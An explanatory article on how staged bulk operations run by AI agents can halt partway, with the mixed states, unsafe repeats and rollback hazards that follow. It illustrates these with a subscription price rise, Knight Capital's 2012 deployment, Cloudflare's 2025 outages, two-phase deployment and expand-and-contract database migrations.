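# When an AI agent's staged bulk operation stops halfway: mixed state, safe repetition and resuming

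## What is left behind when a bulk operation stops halfway?

A bulk operation applies the same change to many items, such as records in a database, files on a disk or servers in a data centre. People usually run large ones in slices, or batches, so that mistakes show early and other users can keep working in between. While the operation runs, the items are in a mixed state, where some have the new form and others still have the old one. This normally lasts minutes or hours, and few people notice it. After a halt, meaning any end to the operation before its last slice, the mixed state lasts until somebody deals with it.

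An AI agent can now do this kind of work. An agent is an AI model that acts on other systems by issuing tool calls (requests to run a command, change a record or contact an outside service), often many in a row without a person between them. The model only writes text, and an ordinary program called the harness does the rest. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines the harness as everything between a person and the model's provider that a multi-step agent needs. The harness sends the model each request, runs the tools requested in the reply, feeds back the results and repeats until the work ends. It also stores the history and enforces limits. The model's only information about the outside world is what the harness passes back, so if a tool's reply is lost, the model, like any other caller, can't tell whether the call took effect.

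### A price rise that stops in slice 38

For example, a company with 1,000,000 subscriptions at $10.00 a month tells an agent to raise the price by 10%. The agent divides the subscriptions into 100 slices of 10,000 and issues one tool call per slice. For each call, the tool sends the company's billing service 10,000 separate writes, one per subscription, and the service acknowledges each write once it has stored the new price. Slices 1 to 37 go through, but the operation stops partway through slice 38. By then the service has acknowledged 4,200 of that slice's writes, the tool has sent 3 more without receiving an answer, and it has not sent the other 5,797.

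| Part of the operation | Subscriptions | Price now |
|---|---|---|
| Slices 1–37, complete | 370,000 | $11.00 |
| Slice 38, acknowledged | 4,200 | $11.00 |
| Slice 38, sent but unanswered | 3 | $10.00 or $11.00 |
| Slice 38, never sent | 5,797 | $10.00 |
| Slices 39–100, never started | 620,000 | $10.00 |

That makes 374,200 changed subscriptions, 3 unknown and 625,797 untouched.

The 3 have an unknown outcome. After a timeout, the sender knows only that no answer came in time. The service may have dropped the write, stored the new price but lost the reply, or still be working on the request. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, and also point out that a batch update may change some records before it returns an error. If the agent in the example receives only "error" for slice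 38, it could easily conclude that slice 38 did not happen, although the update went through for 4,200 customers.

### What halts an operation

Joshi writes that an agent's run can end because it finishes normally, a person presses Stop, it reaches a limit on steps or spending, it meets a failure that retries cannot fix, or a safety stop halts it. A step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow, and Joshi's own harness allows about 100 of them. An agent that used one step for each slice and a few more for preparation would reach that limit shortly before slice 100, even if nothing had gone wrong.

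A crash or error can stop a bulk operation halfway without anyone deciding to stop it. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write and run blocks of code, where one block may put an item in a shopping cart, create an address and place an order. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect. An ordinary exception in the agent's own code is enough to cause this. In 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, they found 1,897 blocks that failed with at least one write call before the failing line. They replayed a sample of 200 such episodes and confirmed that the database had changed in 145. The apps were simulated and most of the models were older, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in a real company, but any agent that can write to outside services can fail in the same way.

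An exhausted budget can stop many agents at once. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematical paper produced with the help of 422 agent runs, reports that an account's spend limit made 29 runs fail at 20:52 on 1 October, 17 within seconds of starting and 12 partway through their work. The orchestrator, which handed out the tasks, checked the journals and relaunched only the unfinished items, telling each new agent to read and complete its predecessor's partial file. This worked because the new agents could see where each half-written file stopped. By contrast, an agent that finds a subscription priced at $11.00 can't tell from the price alone whether it was $10.00 yesterday or has been $11.00 for years.

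The reason for a halt can also determine what runs again afterwards. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a script can start many agents. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if the user stopped the whole run, relaunching the unchanged script keeps the results of agents that had completed. If one agent failed, the relaunch reruns that agent and every agent started after it, including those that had completed. The second relaunch repeats much more work, even though the outside world might look identical in the two cases. It helps to know why a run ended, but harnesses do not always record the reason correctly. Joshi describes errors recorded in the history as "completed", and found that Joshi's own harness stored a reply as whole when the connection had closed without a finish signal.

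### Between slices or inside one

If the price rise had stopped between slices 37 and 38, 370,000 subscriptions would be changed, 630,000 would be untouched and none would be unknown. The number 37 would be enough to describe the whole state if the order of the slices was recorded. If the price rise had stopped partway through a slice, describing the state would require a record for each subscription.

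Some halts can be delayed until the current unit of work is finished. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) presents an agent system in which a pause takes effect only after the current turn is complete. For time limits, the system prompts the agent to consolidate its findings near a soft deadline, which comes before a hard timeout. A harness could similarly apply a spend cap or a routine pause only when the current slice is done. A crash can still interrupt a slice, and a person who sees that the new price is wrong should stop the operation immediately, since finishing slice 38 first would send another 5,797 wrong prices.

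Databases that split a bulk operation themselves can leave the same mixed state. Google's database Spanner can split one update statement into partitions and run each in its own transaction. According to Google Cloud's *Partitioned Data Manipulation Language*, cancelling such an update stops the running partitions and prevents the rest from starting, but does not undo the finished ones. After an error, the statement may have run on some partitions and never on others. Even when the update succeeds, the returned count of modified rows is only a lower bound.

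### Untidy states and broken rules

A mixed state is not always harmful. If each subscription has its own price and the billing program reads that price when it writes the invoice, then 374,200 customers pay $11.00, the rest pay $10.00, and every invoice is correct. The company may dislike this, and customers who compare prices may complain, but the system works.

A mixed state causes more trouble when a program assumes that the items match. Suppose that a business customer has 40 subscriptions, one per employee, and that the billing program reads the price of the first and multiplies it by 40. If 15 of them fall in slice 37 and 25 in slice 38, a halt between the two slices leaves 15 at $11.00 and 25 at $10.00. The program charges $440 instead of the correct $415. Its total was correct before the operation and would have been correct again if the operation had finished. Stopping cleanly between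 slices therefore doesn't prevent this kind of error when related items are split across slices.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, calls such rules consistency constraints. They are assertions about the values in a system and the changes it allows, and every proper change must preserve them. In practice, many are only implicit in code that nobody has read for years, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a given mixed state will be merely untidy or dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital ended up in a dangerous one in 2012, when it had installed new software on some of its servers but not others.

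### Why not one large transaction?

Databases have long used transactions to avoid half-finished work. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace, and other users do not see its changes until it commits (becomes final). If the whole price rise were one transaction, a halt in slice 38 would leave all 1,000,000 subscriptions at $10.00. However, an operation of this size and kind often cannot run as a single transaction.

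One obstacle is that a database commonly hides unfinished changes by locking each changed record until the transaction ends. If a slice takes two minutes, the price rise takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and a customer in slice 1 who wants to change plan has to wait for nearly all of that time. Gray was thinking of systems whose transactions lasted a second or two. He reported that deadlocks, in which two transactions wait forever for each other's locks, appear to rise with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would mean sixteen times as many. Keeping old versions of each record does not solve the problem, because in the designs Gray examined a conflict aborts the writer, and a writer making a million updates will meet many conflicts. Size limits are another obstacle. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that a single ordinary Spanner statement fails if it generates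 more than 80,000 modifications, far fewer than a million price changes need.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed avoiding long-held locks by breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. The system guarantees that either all of them complete or compensating transactions amend what was done. Each transaction holds its locks only briefly, but other users can see the work half finished. Staged operations involve the same trade-off, often without the guarantee.

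The second obstacle is that the change may involve several systems. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a complete transaction for the company that takes it, and once it is final, the travel agent can only cancel it with another transaction. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the more recent example of a software deployment that reserves capacity, redirects traffic and updates an inventory. Each service can handle its own step correctly while the deployment as a whole remains half done. Some protocols can commit a change across several systems at once, but every system has to take part, and as Zhu and colleagues note, a local transaction cannot make an uncooperative remote service atomic. If the price rise must also reach an outside payment provider, the company's database cannot guarantee that the provider has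 applied it.

A bulk operation that stops halfway can also leave effects outside any database. Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and his examples include a cash dispenser paying out. An email announcing the new price is also a real action. Gray's remedy is to delay such actions until the transaction commits, which would work for the emails. It works less well for a subscription that comes due during those 3 hours and 20 minutes, because the customer has to be charged either the old price or the new one.

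### The vocabulary of recovery

Without a single transaction, whoever cleans up needs a few terms.

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Set the price to $11.00" is idempotent, and "raise the price by 10%" is not.

A checkpoint is a durable record of progress from which an operation can continue. In the example, it could be a line written to disk after each slice, such as "37 complete".

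Rolling back means returning changed items to their earlier state. Here, that requires setting 374,200 prices back to $10.00 and finding out whether the 3 prices in an unknown state also need to be reset.

Rolling forward means bringing the remaining items to the new state, after repairing the fault if one caused the halt. Here, that requires raising the 625,797 untouched prices to $11.00 and, again, settling the 3.

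Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one that cannot be undone. If the company has already charged a customer $11.00 and then decides to roll back the price increase, restoring the old price of $10.00 does not return the extra money, so the company also refunds $1.00.

The first charge still appears on the customer's bank statement. Compensation can also fail (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026), and a batch of several hundred thousand refunds is itself a bulk operation that can stop halfway. Agent software has little support for any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers.

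### The naive restart

The obvious response to a halt, giving the agent the same instruction again from slice 1, raises some prices twice, because each pass multiplies the price by 1.1. The 374,200 subscriptions that the first pass had reached go from $10.00 to $11.00 and then to $12.10, so those customers together pay $411,620 a month too much. Another 625,797 rise to the correct $11.00, and each of the 3 unknown ones ends up at either $11.00 or $12.10. The company still has a mixed state, but the second pass's log contains no error because all 100 slices succeeded.

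Google Cloud warns that multiplying a marketing budget by 1.5 is not safe to repeat, while setting it to 1,000 is. Spanner may run a partitioned statement more than once on the same rows because of network retries, so this error can occur even when the operation doesn't stop halfway.

In 70.6% of the 1,897 failed blocks that Trofimov and Novikov identified, the agent rewrote its code and issued the earlier writes again. Some of those repeats were harmless, since a write that sets a fixed value can run twice with the same result. But *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why restarting is a poor default for agents. Replaying a failed task assumes that the task is idempotent (safe to repeat) and deterministic (it does the same things in the same order each time), and agents guarantee neither. The restarted agent might divide the subscriptions by sign-up date when the first one used customer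 numbers, so "37 complete" would refer to slices that no longer exist.

With the original slices and the checkpoint both intact, the agent could skip the first 370,000 subscriptions and resume at slice 38. That is far better, but it would still repeat the price change for the 4,200 customers whose new prices the service had already acknowledged. They would pay $12.10 unless each write carried an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the billing service detect a repeat.

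## What goes wrong when only part of a fleet has been changed?

Companies run large services on a fleet, a group of servers that do the same job and share the incoming work. They usually update the software on a few servers at a time so that the service stays available. Until every server has the new version, both versions are running, and if they treat the same request differently, the outcome depends on which server receives it. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after one of eight servers kept its old software.

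### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight was a large broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main public account of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

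The fault arose in SMARS, Knight's automatic order router. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading system and, for each one, sent one or more "child" orders to outside trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new SMARS code to take part in it.

Knight intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that came with an order. A "yes" would send the order through the new scheme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

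By then Power Peg was defective. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. It would then keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nobody used it.

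Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a Knight system began sending a group of employees automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. A separate set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, triggered them, but the underlying cause was the same missing code. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, its staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on these warnings.

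After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position (shares sold but not owned) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

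No automatic limit stopped SMARS. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technicians searched for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders were still coming in, so these servers started running Power Peg too.

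What a server did depended both on its code and on the flag of the order it received:

| | Flag not set | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Safe: Power Peg stays inactive | **Dangerous: Power Peg starts and does not stop** |
| New code | Safe: ordinary routing | Safe: the order goes through the new scheme |

Before 27 July, every server ran the old code and no order used the flag, which was safe. At the opening on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code and received flagged orders, which was also safe, but the eighth received flagged orders while still running the old code, which was dangerous. Uninstalling the new code put the other seven in the same dangerous state. The technicians may have expected to restore the situation of late July, but they reversed only the code change, and the orders still used the flag.

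To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders before removing the code that could handle them. It could also have disconnected SMARS from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### An omission that looked like success

A technician left one server out of Knight's deployment, and the firm believed that the operation was complete. The servers were in the same state as if somebody had deliberately stopped the deployment after the seventh. But a person who stops a deployment knows that the fleet is mixed and can keep flagged orders away from it. Knight saw no reason to do so and joined the new scheme on schedule.

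The price rise could go wrong in the same way. If the tool changed only 4,200 of the 10,000 subscriptions in slice 38 but reported the slice as done, the agent would continue through slice 100. The log would show 100 completed slices, and nobody would look for the other 5,800 subscriptions, which might still have the old price.

### Would a second check have averted the loss?

The SEC argues that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident. It similarly argues that Knight could have built the e-mails into its monitoring, and that a retest in 2005 could have shown that the counter was disabled.

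John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objects to this kind of reasoning in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*. Statements about what people could or should have done are counterfactuals, which describe events that did not happen and so can't explain why people acted as they did. The technician presumably thought that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw asks what gave the technician that confidence, such as a dashboard or other feedback from the deployment, but the order doesn't include that information. Nor does it include whether staff had received such e-mails before and had reason to distrust them. Allspaw thinks the SEC did a regulator's job of comparing conduct with rules, and that engineers should not read the result as an explanation of the accident. He adds that it is unsurprising to try going back to the last working version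 when trouble follows a deployment.

A reader signing as JC replied under the post that the SEC's criticism was not just hindsight, because it had required risk controls at the point of market access since 2010. This seems right about the missing trading limits, which would have reduced the loss whatever had caused the faulty orders. It doesn't show whether a second technician would have found the missed server. A second technician who relied on the same feedback that reassured the first would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion.

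Test orders could easily have missed the fault as well. Suppose SMARS had assigned each order to one of the eight servers at random. A single flagged test order would have had a 7/8 chance of reaching a correctly updated server, and ten test orders would all have succeeded with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. Knight would have needed 18 test orders for a 90% chance of reaching the eighth server. Reading the installed version from each server takes eight requests and is certain to find the old version if the list of servers is complete. An agent that updates a fleet should finish by reading the version from every server, because it can't tell from a count of its successful tool calls which version each server is running.

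### How versions fail to work together

Knight's loss was extreme, but faults between versions are a familiar problem. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 upgrade failures from the bug trackers of eight widely used open-source systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. In 63% of the cases, the code in two versions relied on incompatible assumptions about the data passed between them. In another 33%, the upgrade procedure conflicted with the system's normal operation. Two thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Of the 112 failures they could date, 70 came to light only after the new version was released.

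One version of the software can pass data to another in stored files or in network messages. Incompatible messages cause trouble only in a rolling upgrade, where servers are upgraded in turn and both versions run at the same time. In one Cassandra case, developers changed the format of an identifier in the messages that servers use to keep each other informed. When servers still on the old version received these messages, they started a migration and got stuck in it because they could not parse the identifier. The whole cluster stopped working.

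In 16 or 18 of the 123 cases (the paper gives both figures), the symptoms lasted only as long as the rolling upgrade. All of these cases affected most or all users. If such an upgrade stops halfway, the symptoms continue until somebody finishes or reverses the upgrade.

About two thirds of the incompatibilities concerned syntax, where one version could not parse what the other had written. Knight's flag resembles the remaining third, where both versions can read the data but interpret it differently. For example, an old client of the messaging system Kafka sent a request with one field set to its default value. The newer server read the field correctly, interpreted the default as meaning that a certain expiry time would not be needed, and failed when it used that time anyway. Checks on data formats won't find this type of fault, because the format is correct.

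The study can't show how often upgrades fail, because Zhang and colleagues searched for reports containing the word "upgrade". They note that only 7 of the 198 failures in an earlier random sample were upgrade failures. Bug trackers also record software faults more than installation mistakes, so a missed server would rarely appear in them. *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009), which used three other sources of data, found that errors in the upgrade procedure were the leading cause of failed upgrades in enterprise systems. Knight's accident required both a procedural error and two software versions that handled a flag differently.

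Many of these faults should be easy to reproduce, because none of the 123 needed more than three servers and close to 90% occurred every time the right versions and operations were combined. Developers still miss them. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates upgrade tests automatically. The tool found 15 previously unknown data-format faults in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Six crash the cluster, and four lose or corrupt data.

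### Cloudflare's good and bad files

The symptoms of a partly changed fleet may come and go, which makes the cause hard to find. This happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, according to the company's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to tell automated visitors from human ones. The model reads a "feature file" that lists the traits to use. Every five minutes, a query on a database cluster produced a new feature file, and Cloudflare sent it to all of its machines. On 18 November, engineers were gradually changing permissions on the cluster. On the parts they had already changed, the query also returned entries from a second set of tables, because it had no filter to exclude them. The resulting file was twice the usual size and exceeded a limit of 200 features. The software that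 handled the traffic could not deal with the excess and crashed.

While only some of the database servers had the new permissions, each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on the server. The network failed, recovered when a good file went out, and then failed again. Prince writes that this was very unusual for an internal error, and the team first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, went down at the same time by coincidence and made an attack seem more likely. The failure became constant only when every database server had the new permissions.

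A mix of good and bad files can also make a useless repair look successful. If half of the cluster had the change and the query was equally likely to run anywhere, three files in a row would all be good one time in eight. An engineer who attempted a repair just before those three files would see about fifteen minutes without errors.

The failures began at about 11:20, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Engineers ended the outage by stopping the production of new files, testing an earlier file, sending it to the whole network and restarting the traffic software. That software had been working with such files until that morning. Knight's technicians also went back to an older version, but theirs was old code that had never handled the new orders correctly.

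Making a change in stages normally limits the damage from a mistake, but not when one part of the system affects the whole. Cloudflare had been changing the database step by step, and the changed part of the cluster produced a file for the entire network. Knight's eighth server likewise traded on behalf of the whole firm.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers with roughly 28% of its web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had used a kill switch to turn off some test rules. They had often used it before, but never on a rule of this type. Two versions of the traffic software were in use, and the new setting reached the whole fleet within seconds. It triggered an old bug in the older version, while the newer version continued to work. As at Knight, one version of the code was unsafe with one value of a setting.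 Here the engineers ended the outage by reversing the setting, without changing the code.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that by May 2026 the company had switched to distributing most settings gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback, and that its software continues with the last good configuration if it can't read a new one. Gradual distribution should catch more mistakes early, but it also keeps the fleet in a mixed state for longer. That is acceptable only if the old and new forms can work side by side.

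### Two-phase deployment

Engineers can arrange a change so that every mixture of versions along the way is safe. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a common method, called two-phase deployment, using a service that stores its data in the text format XML and needs to switch to another format, JSON. If Amazon made the switch in one step, the updated servers would write JSON while the others could still read only XML. Instead, it uses an intermediate version:

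| Version | Can read | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML |
| V2 | XML and JSON | XML |
| V3 | XML and JSON | JSON |

Every server moves from V1 to V2 in the Prepare phase, then from V2 to V3 in the Activate phase. A mixture of versions is safe if each version can read everything the others write and everything already in storage.

During Prepare, the fleet contains V1 and V2. Both versions read and write XML, so the deployment can stop after any number of servers. It can also go back to V1, since no JSON exists yet.

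During Activate, the fleet contains V2 and V3. Together they write both formats, and each can read both. The deployment can again stop at any point or roll back to V2, which can read any JSON V3 has written.

V1 and V3 must never run together, because V1 can't read what V3 writes. Any server that missed the Prepare phase would fail at the first JSON record it read. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers is healthy, which would hide such a server. Amazon therefore verifies that every server has the Prepare change before activating the new format.

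Engineers can reverse either phase alone, but they can't safely roll all the way back from V3 to V1, because V1 can't read the JSON in storage. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the phases, until it is confident it won't need V1 again. Later versions must also read XML until engineers have converted every old record to JSON. Database engineers use a similar approach called expand-and-contract, in which they add the new form beside the old one and remove the old one last.

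The method also works for changes that do not seem to affect a format. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. Raising the interval to ten seconds means editing one number, but halfway through the deployment the old servers would disconnect from the new ones. In the Prepare phase, all servers therefore change to tolerate gaps of ten seconds while still sending a signal every five. They switch to sending it every ten seconds only in the Activate phase.

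All of this assumes that V2 can read the new format. In 24 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers had written code to read the other version's data, but the code had bugs. Amazon looks for such faults by updating about half of a test fleet, then the rest, and then rolling everything back. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. The test fleet has to resemble the real one. Amazon once had a test environment with a single server for each service, so two versions never ran together there, and a change that had passed every test caused errors in production.

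### What to check before rolling back

Knight's plan was close to a two-phase deployment. It began installing the new code on 27 July, and the flagged orders came only on 1 August, so every server should have been ready for them. But Knight did not check that all eight servers had the new code before then. A new flag would probably have made the omission less costly, because it would not have triggered Power Peg in the old code.

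Knight also rolled back in the wrong order. Amazon recommends updating the servers that read a new format before those that write it, and rolling back the writing servers first. Knight's technicians removed the code that could handle flagged orders while other systems were still sending them.

Before rolling back, the person or agent in charge should therefore make sure that the old code is safe with the current inputs and stored data. The old code worked last week, but its inputs were different then.

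Stored data can cause the same problem as incoming orders. Suppose the agent in the price example writes each new price in a new record format, which includes the date the price takes effect, and the company has updated its billing program to read both formats. After the halt in slice 38, 374,200 records are in the new format, and 3 more may be. If the company reinstalls the old billing program, that program may fail on these records, or read the new price and ignore the date. The company could keep running the updated program, which is safe with both formats, while it decides what to do about the prices.

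Knight did not have that much time, because its position grew with every minute of trading. When nobody can quickly establish whether the old code is safe, disconnecting the faulty system is better than experimenting with it while it runs. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to Knight's customers, but it would also have stopped the unwanted trades.

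## How can a database migration be made safe to stop at any stage?

A database migration changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column to a table or changing a column's type. Programs keep using the table during the migration, so engineers often use a method called expand-and-contract, in which they add the new form beside the old one and remove the old one last. Thoughtworks' *API expand-contract* (2021) also calls this "parallel change", and Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces the idea to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky.

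### Moving a price from text to a number

Suppose the company in the price example stores its prices as text, in a column called `price_text`. The column can hold entries like "10,00" or "free until March", which a program can't reliably raise by 10%. The company wants to replace this column with a numeric one, `price_number`.

A single command can change the type of the existing column. According to boringSQL, a site about the database PostgreSQL, a similar command that enlarges an integer column must read and rewrite every row, and must wait for concurrent queries to release their locks. Other users can't read or change the table during the rewrite. If the command fails, PostgreSQL keeps the old column, so stopping partway doesn't damage the data. But when it succeeds, every server still running code written for text immediately gets numbers, and some may fail.

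Expand-and-contract divides the same change into seven stages:

1. **Add the column.** The company adds `price_number`, which is empty and which no program uses.
2. **Write both.** Every server that sets a price now writes it to both columns, but all of them still read `price_text`. Hodgson (2023) calls this a dual write.
3. **Backfill.** A job goes through the existing rows and fills `price_number` from `price_text`.
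4. **Compare.** Another job checks that the two columns agree in every row, and somebody looks into each mismatch.
5. **Switch reads.** Programs read `price_number` but still write both columns.
6. **Stop writing the old column.** Programs write only `price_number`.
7. **Drop the old column.** The company deletes `price_text`.

Each change to the programs must reach every server before the next stage begins, as in the two-phase deployments that Amazon uses for code.

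If an agent ran the backfill in the same 100 slices as the price rise and halted in the same place, 374,200 rows would have a value in `price_number`, 3 might have one, and up to 625,797 would still be empty. The billing program reads only `price_text`, so every invoice would still be correct, and the company could leave the table like this for a year.

| Last stage completed | Can the migration stay here indefinitely? | Can the company go back? | What does going back lose? |
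|---|---|---|---|
| Add the column | Yes | Yes, by dropping the new column | Nothing |
| Write both | Yes, at the cost of extra writes | Yes | Nothing |
| Backfill, even if only partly done | Yes | Yes | Only the copying work |
| Compare | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Switch reads | Yes, while every server writes both columns | Yes, by switching reads back | Nothing, since text can hold any number |
| **Stop writing the old column** | Yes, if nothing still reads the old column | **Only after copying newer prices back** | **Otherwise, every price change since this stage began** |
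| Drop the old column | Yes, the migration is finished | Only by building a new text column | Any text that the number did not preserve |

### Where going back starts to lose data

Switching back to the old column, `price_text`, becomes unsafe once servers stop writing to it. Until then it holds every current price, and programs can return to it. Afterwards it holds only the prices from before that stage. If the agent carried out the 10% price rise the next day, the new prices would be only in `price_number`. If the company then switched its programs back to `price_text`, it would charge all 1,000,000 customers $10.00 again, and no error would appear in any log.

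Going back to the old column becomes unsafe as soon as the first server stops writing to it. If one server in eight has stopped, about an eighth of new price changes are missing from `price_text`, and nobody can tell from that column which ones. Even if the company halts the deployment at that point, it can't safely go back until it makes that server write both columns again and then copies the missing prices into `price_text`.

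Copying back works here because a program can turn every number into text. After the company drops `price_text`, it can rebuild the column from the numbers, but it can't recover an entry such as "free until March" that became 0.00. Such entries should show up in the comparison, and the company has to store them elsewhere before it deletes anything. A backup from before the drop would contain the original text, but not prices set since then.

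The company must compare the two columns before servers stop writing the old one, because later changes will appear only in the new column. If the database requires a value in `price_text`, the company must also remove that requirement before servers stop supplying one, or it will be unable to add new subscriptions.

### When a backfill meets a live update

A backfill that runs while customers use the system can overwrite a new price with an old one. Take subscription 42:

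| Step | Event | `price_text` | `price_number` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The backfill reads "10.00" | 10.00 | empty |
| 2 | The customer changes plan, and a server writes the new price to both columns | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 3 | The backfill writes the value it read in step 1 | 12.00 | **10.00** |

The customer would pay too little once programs switched to the new column. The risk grows with the time between reading and writing. A job that converts a slice in memory may take a second, while an agent that reads the slice with one tool call and writes it with another may take minutes. If the agent halts between the two calls and resumes the next morning with the values in its history, it writes the previous day's prices.

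A conditional write prevents this. The backfill changes the row only if the text is still what it read:

```sql
UPDATE subscriptions
SET price_number = 10.00
WHERE id = 42 AND price_text = '10.00';
```

In step 3 the text is "12.00", so the command matches no row and the price stays at 12.00. If the customer changes plan after the backfill's write, the server updates both columns and the result is again correct. If somebody has deleted subscription 42, the command does not recreate it. Running the command again is also harmless, so an agent that doesn't know where it stopped can restart the backfill from slice 1.

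Many backfills use a simpler condition and write only where `price_number` is empty. That also handles the case in the table, but it can leave a wrong price when the backfill follows an incomplete deployment. Suppose one server writes 12.00 to both columns, and another server that missed the update later writes 15.00 only to `price_text`. Because `price_number` already contains 12.00, a backfill that looks for empty fields skips the row. A backfill that checks `price_text` instead would replace 12.00 with 15.00.

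If the outdated server writes to a row after the backfill has processed it, the text changes but the number doesn't, and the backfill never returns to correct it. No condition can prevent this, so every server must write both columns before the backfill starts. A missed server, like the eighth one at Knight Capital, would keep causing a few mismatches at a time, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison over several days.

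A backfill can also avoid the race by converting each row in a single database command that reads the text and writes the number. The database locks the row while the command runs. This isn't possible when the conversion needs an outside program, or when the new data goes to another system.

### Copying to another system

Companies often copy rows from a database into a search index, a cache or a data warehouse. The target can't check the source's current value as part of its own write, so the copying program has to work out which copied rows are out of date. *Generalized DBLog* (Andreakis, 2026) analyses a method Netflix developed for this, which uses the database's change log, an ordered record of every committed change.

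The program writes a marker to a small table in the source database, reads a chunk of rows, then writes another marker. Both markers appear in the change log like any other change. The program checks the changes logged between them and discards every copied row that one of those changes affects. Suppose it reads the value V1 for key 42, and the log records an update to V2 between the markers. The program drops V1, and the target receives V2 from the log. If the log records a deletion instead, dropping the copied row prevents the deleted record from reappearing.

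According to *A Theoretical Study of DBLog* (2026), a copy that combines chunks of rows with logged changes can pause and resume between chunks, so the operator doesn't have to start again after a halt. Andreakis proves that the copied rows and logged changes together reproduce the source, even though the program reads the chunks at different times. The proof, which computer proof checkers have confirmed, assumes that the log is complete and in order, that the chunks don't overlap, and that each read falls between its two markers. It doesn't cover changes to the table's structure during the copy, and the target must still correctly apply the rows and changes it receives.

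Writing to both places directly from the application is riskier when they are separate systems. In the price example, both columns belong to the same row, and one command changes both or neither. If `price_number` were in another company's database, a crash just after a server sent the new price would leave it unclear whether the price had been saved. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) proves that the sender's records alone can't show whether the write was accepted. Andreakis constructs two situations in which the sender's records are identical, but the receiver has accepted the write in only one. Any recovery rule that uses only those records makes the same choice in both, so it either repeats the write in the first situation or omits it in the second. The comparison stage therefore has to read the receiving system.

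### Google's rule of two adjacent versions

Google faced a harder form of the problem with F1, the database behind its advertising business. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes a system of hundreds of servers that share the same stored data. Each server keeps its own copy of the schema, the description of the tables, columns and indexes. The system has no reliable list of running servers, so nobody can check which version each one has. Google also could not take even part of the database offline.

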